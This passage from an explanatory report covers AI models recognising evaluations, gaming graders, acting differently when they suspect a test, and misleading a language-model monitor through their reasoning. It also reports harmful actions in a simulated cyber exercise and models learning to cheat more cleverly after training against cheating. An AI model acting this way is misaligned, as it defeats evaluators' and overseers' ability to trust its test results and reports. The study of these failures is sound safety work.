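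The researchers changed the models' beliefs through training because a model might suspect a trap if its instructions stated a grader's preference. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised a conflict between the grader's and users' preferences as a test, and wrote the code in the style that users preferred.

### Why passing a test becomes weaker evidence

The UK AI Security Institute reported that, in 96% of its test cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

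A model can consider that it may be being tested without changing what it does. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites another measure, taken from Anthropic's report on the released model. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge using readings of the model's internal activations concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

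Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it thinks it is being tested and in 20% when it thinks it is not. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, evaluators will see it misbehave in about 1.8% of them. If it suspects a test in only 10% of deployment cases, it will misbehave in about 18% of those. In the extreme case, a model whose only goal is to please its grader passes as often as one that shares its developers' aims, so a pass gives evaluators no evidence about which kind of model they have.

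Mythos 5 did harm while describing its surroundings as simulated, so a test that looks artificial may also make a model seem more dangerous than it would be in ordinary use. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) reports that OpenAI found some evidence for this. Models that scored higher on "metagaming", or reasoning about how they are being assessed, followed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests.

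Even a clear improvement in test results can therefore come from better training or from the model recognising the test. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explains the better behaviour of newer Claude models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers the new models' behaviour in real settings harder to predict for this reason. Evaluators can make tests more realistic and compare the results with records of real use. The problem would disappear if a model behaved the same whether or not it expected a test, but showing this also requires evidence from cases that the model believes are real.

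### Comparing reasoning with statements

One safeguard compares a model's public statements with its private reasoning. Payne did this in the simulated nuclear crises, where Claude's reasoning showed that it deliberately went further than it had signalled. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a test of honesty, first elicits a model's belief and then pressures the model to contradict it. A model that gives a wrong answer it believes loses marks for accuracy but not for honesty.

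A model's private reasoning is useful but incomplete evidence. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, two stages of o3 mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. The reasoning can also mislead a reader. In the PyPI incident, one of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions without the reasoning but only about 1% with it, because the reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing was real. In another incident, though, the monitor would probably have missed the harm if the model hadn't described it in its reasoning. It therefore makes sense to run one check with the reasoning and another on the actions alone. The receiver in *ℵ-IPOMDP* similarly looks for manipulation in the pattern of offers, without relying on the sender's account of itself.

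### Looking for deception in activations

A probe could in principle detect a lie that never appears in the model's reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite findings by Anthropic that suggest this is possible. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where neither the instructions nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, pushing the activations away from the representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour, which suggests the model was using that information.

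The tools gave weaker evidence in the PyPI incident. One turned activations into short descriptions, and another scored how closely the activations resembled those that usually precede a given word. The results suggested that some of Mythos 5's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or overstated its confidence, but Anthropic warns that the descriptions can be invented and that both tools are hard to interpret.

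False alarms are also a problem when deception is rare. Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, only about 9% of the flagged answers will be deceptive. The probe could still help people decide which answers to examine, but a flag alone would not prove that the model lied. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood.

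### Training for honesty

Sahbane and colleagues compared two ways to train an agent not to deceive. The simpler method removes the agent's influence on the other player's decision during training. In the game with the weak signaller, this produced honest play because the agent no longer gained anything by looking strong. But in a game where the agent could earn points only by influencing the other player's decision, honestly or deceptively, it learned nothing. The other method, shielding, checks each new policy against the definition of deception and keeps only policies that pass. Shielding produced honest play in both games, but it needs a safe policy to start from. The check also covered every possible situation, which was feasible only because the games were tiny.

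There is no such complete check for language models, so developers train them on examples and test them on new cases. Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning in scenarios held out of training. In the simulated cybersecurity exercise, Claude Opus 5 took severely harmful actions in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after writing that the environment was a simulation, which was true, so the test can't show how they would act in a situation they accepted as real.

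Training against deception can also fail to make a model honest. Christiano warns that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A possible reason, according to Højmark and colleagues, is that the training changes only what a model believes its grader will reward in that setting. The model would then be honest where it expects the grader to reward honesty, but might not be elsewhere.
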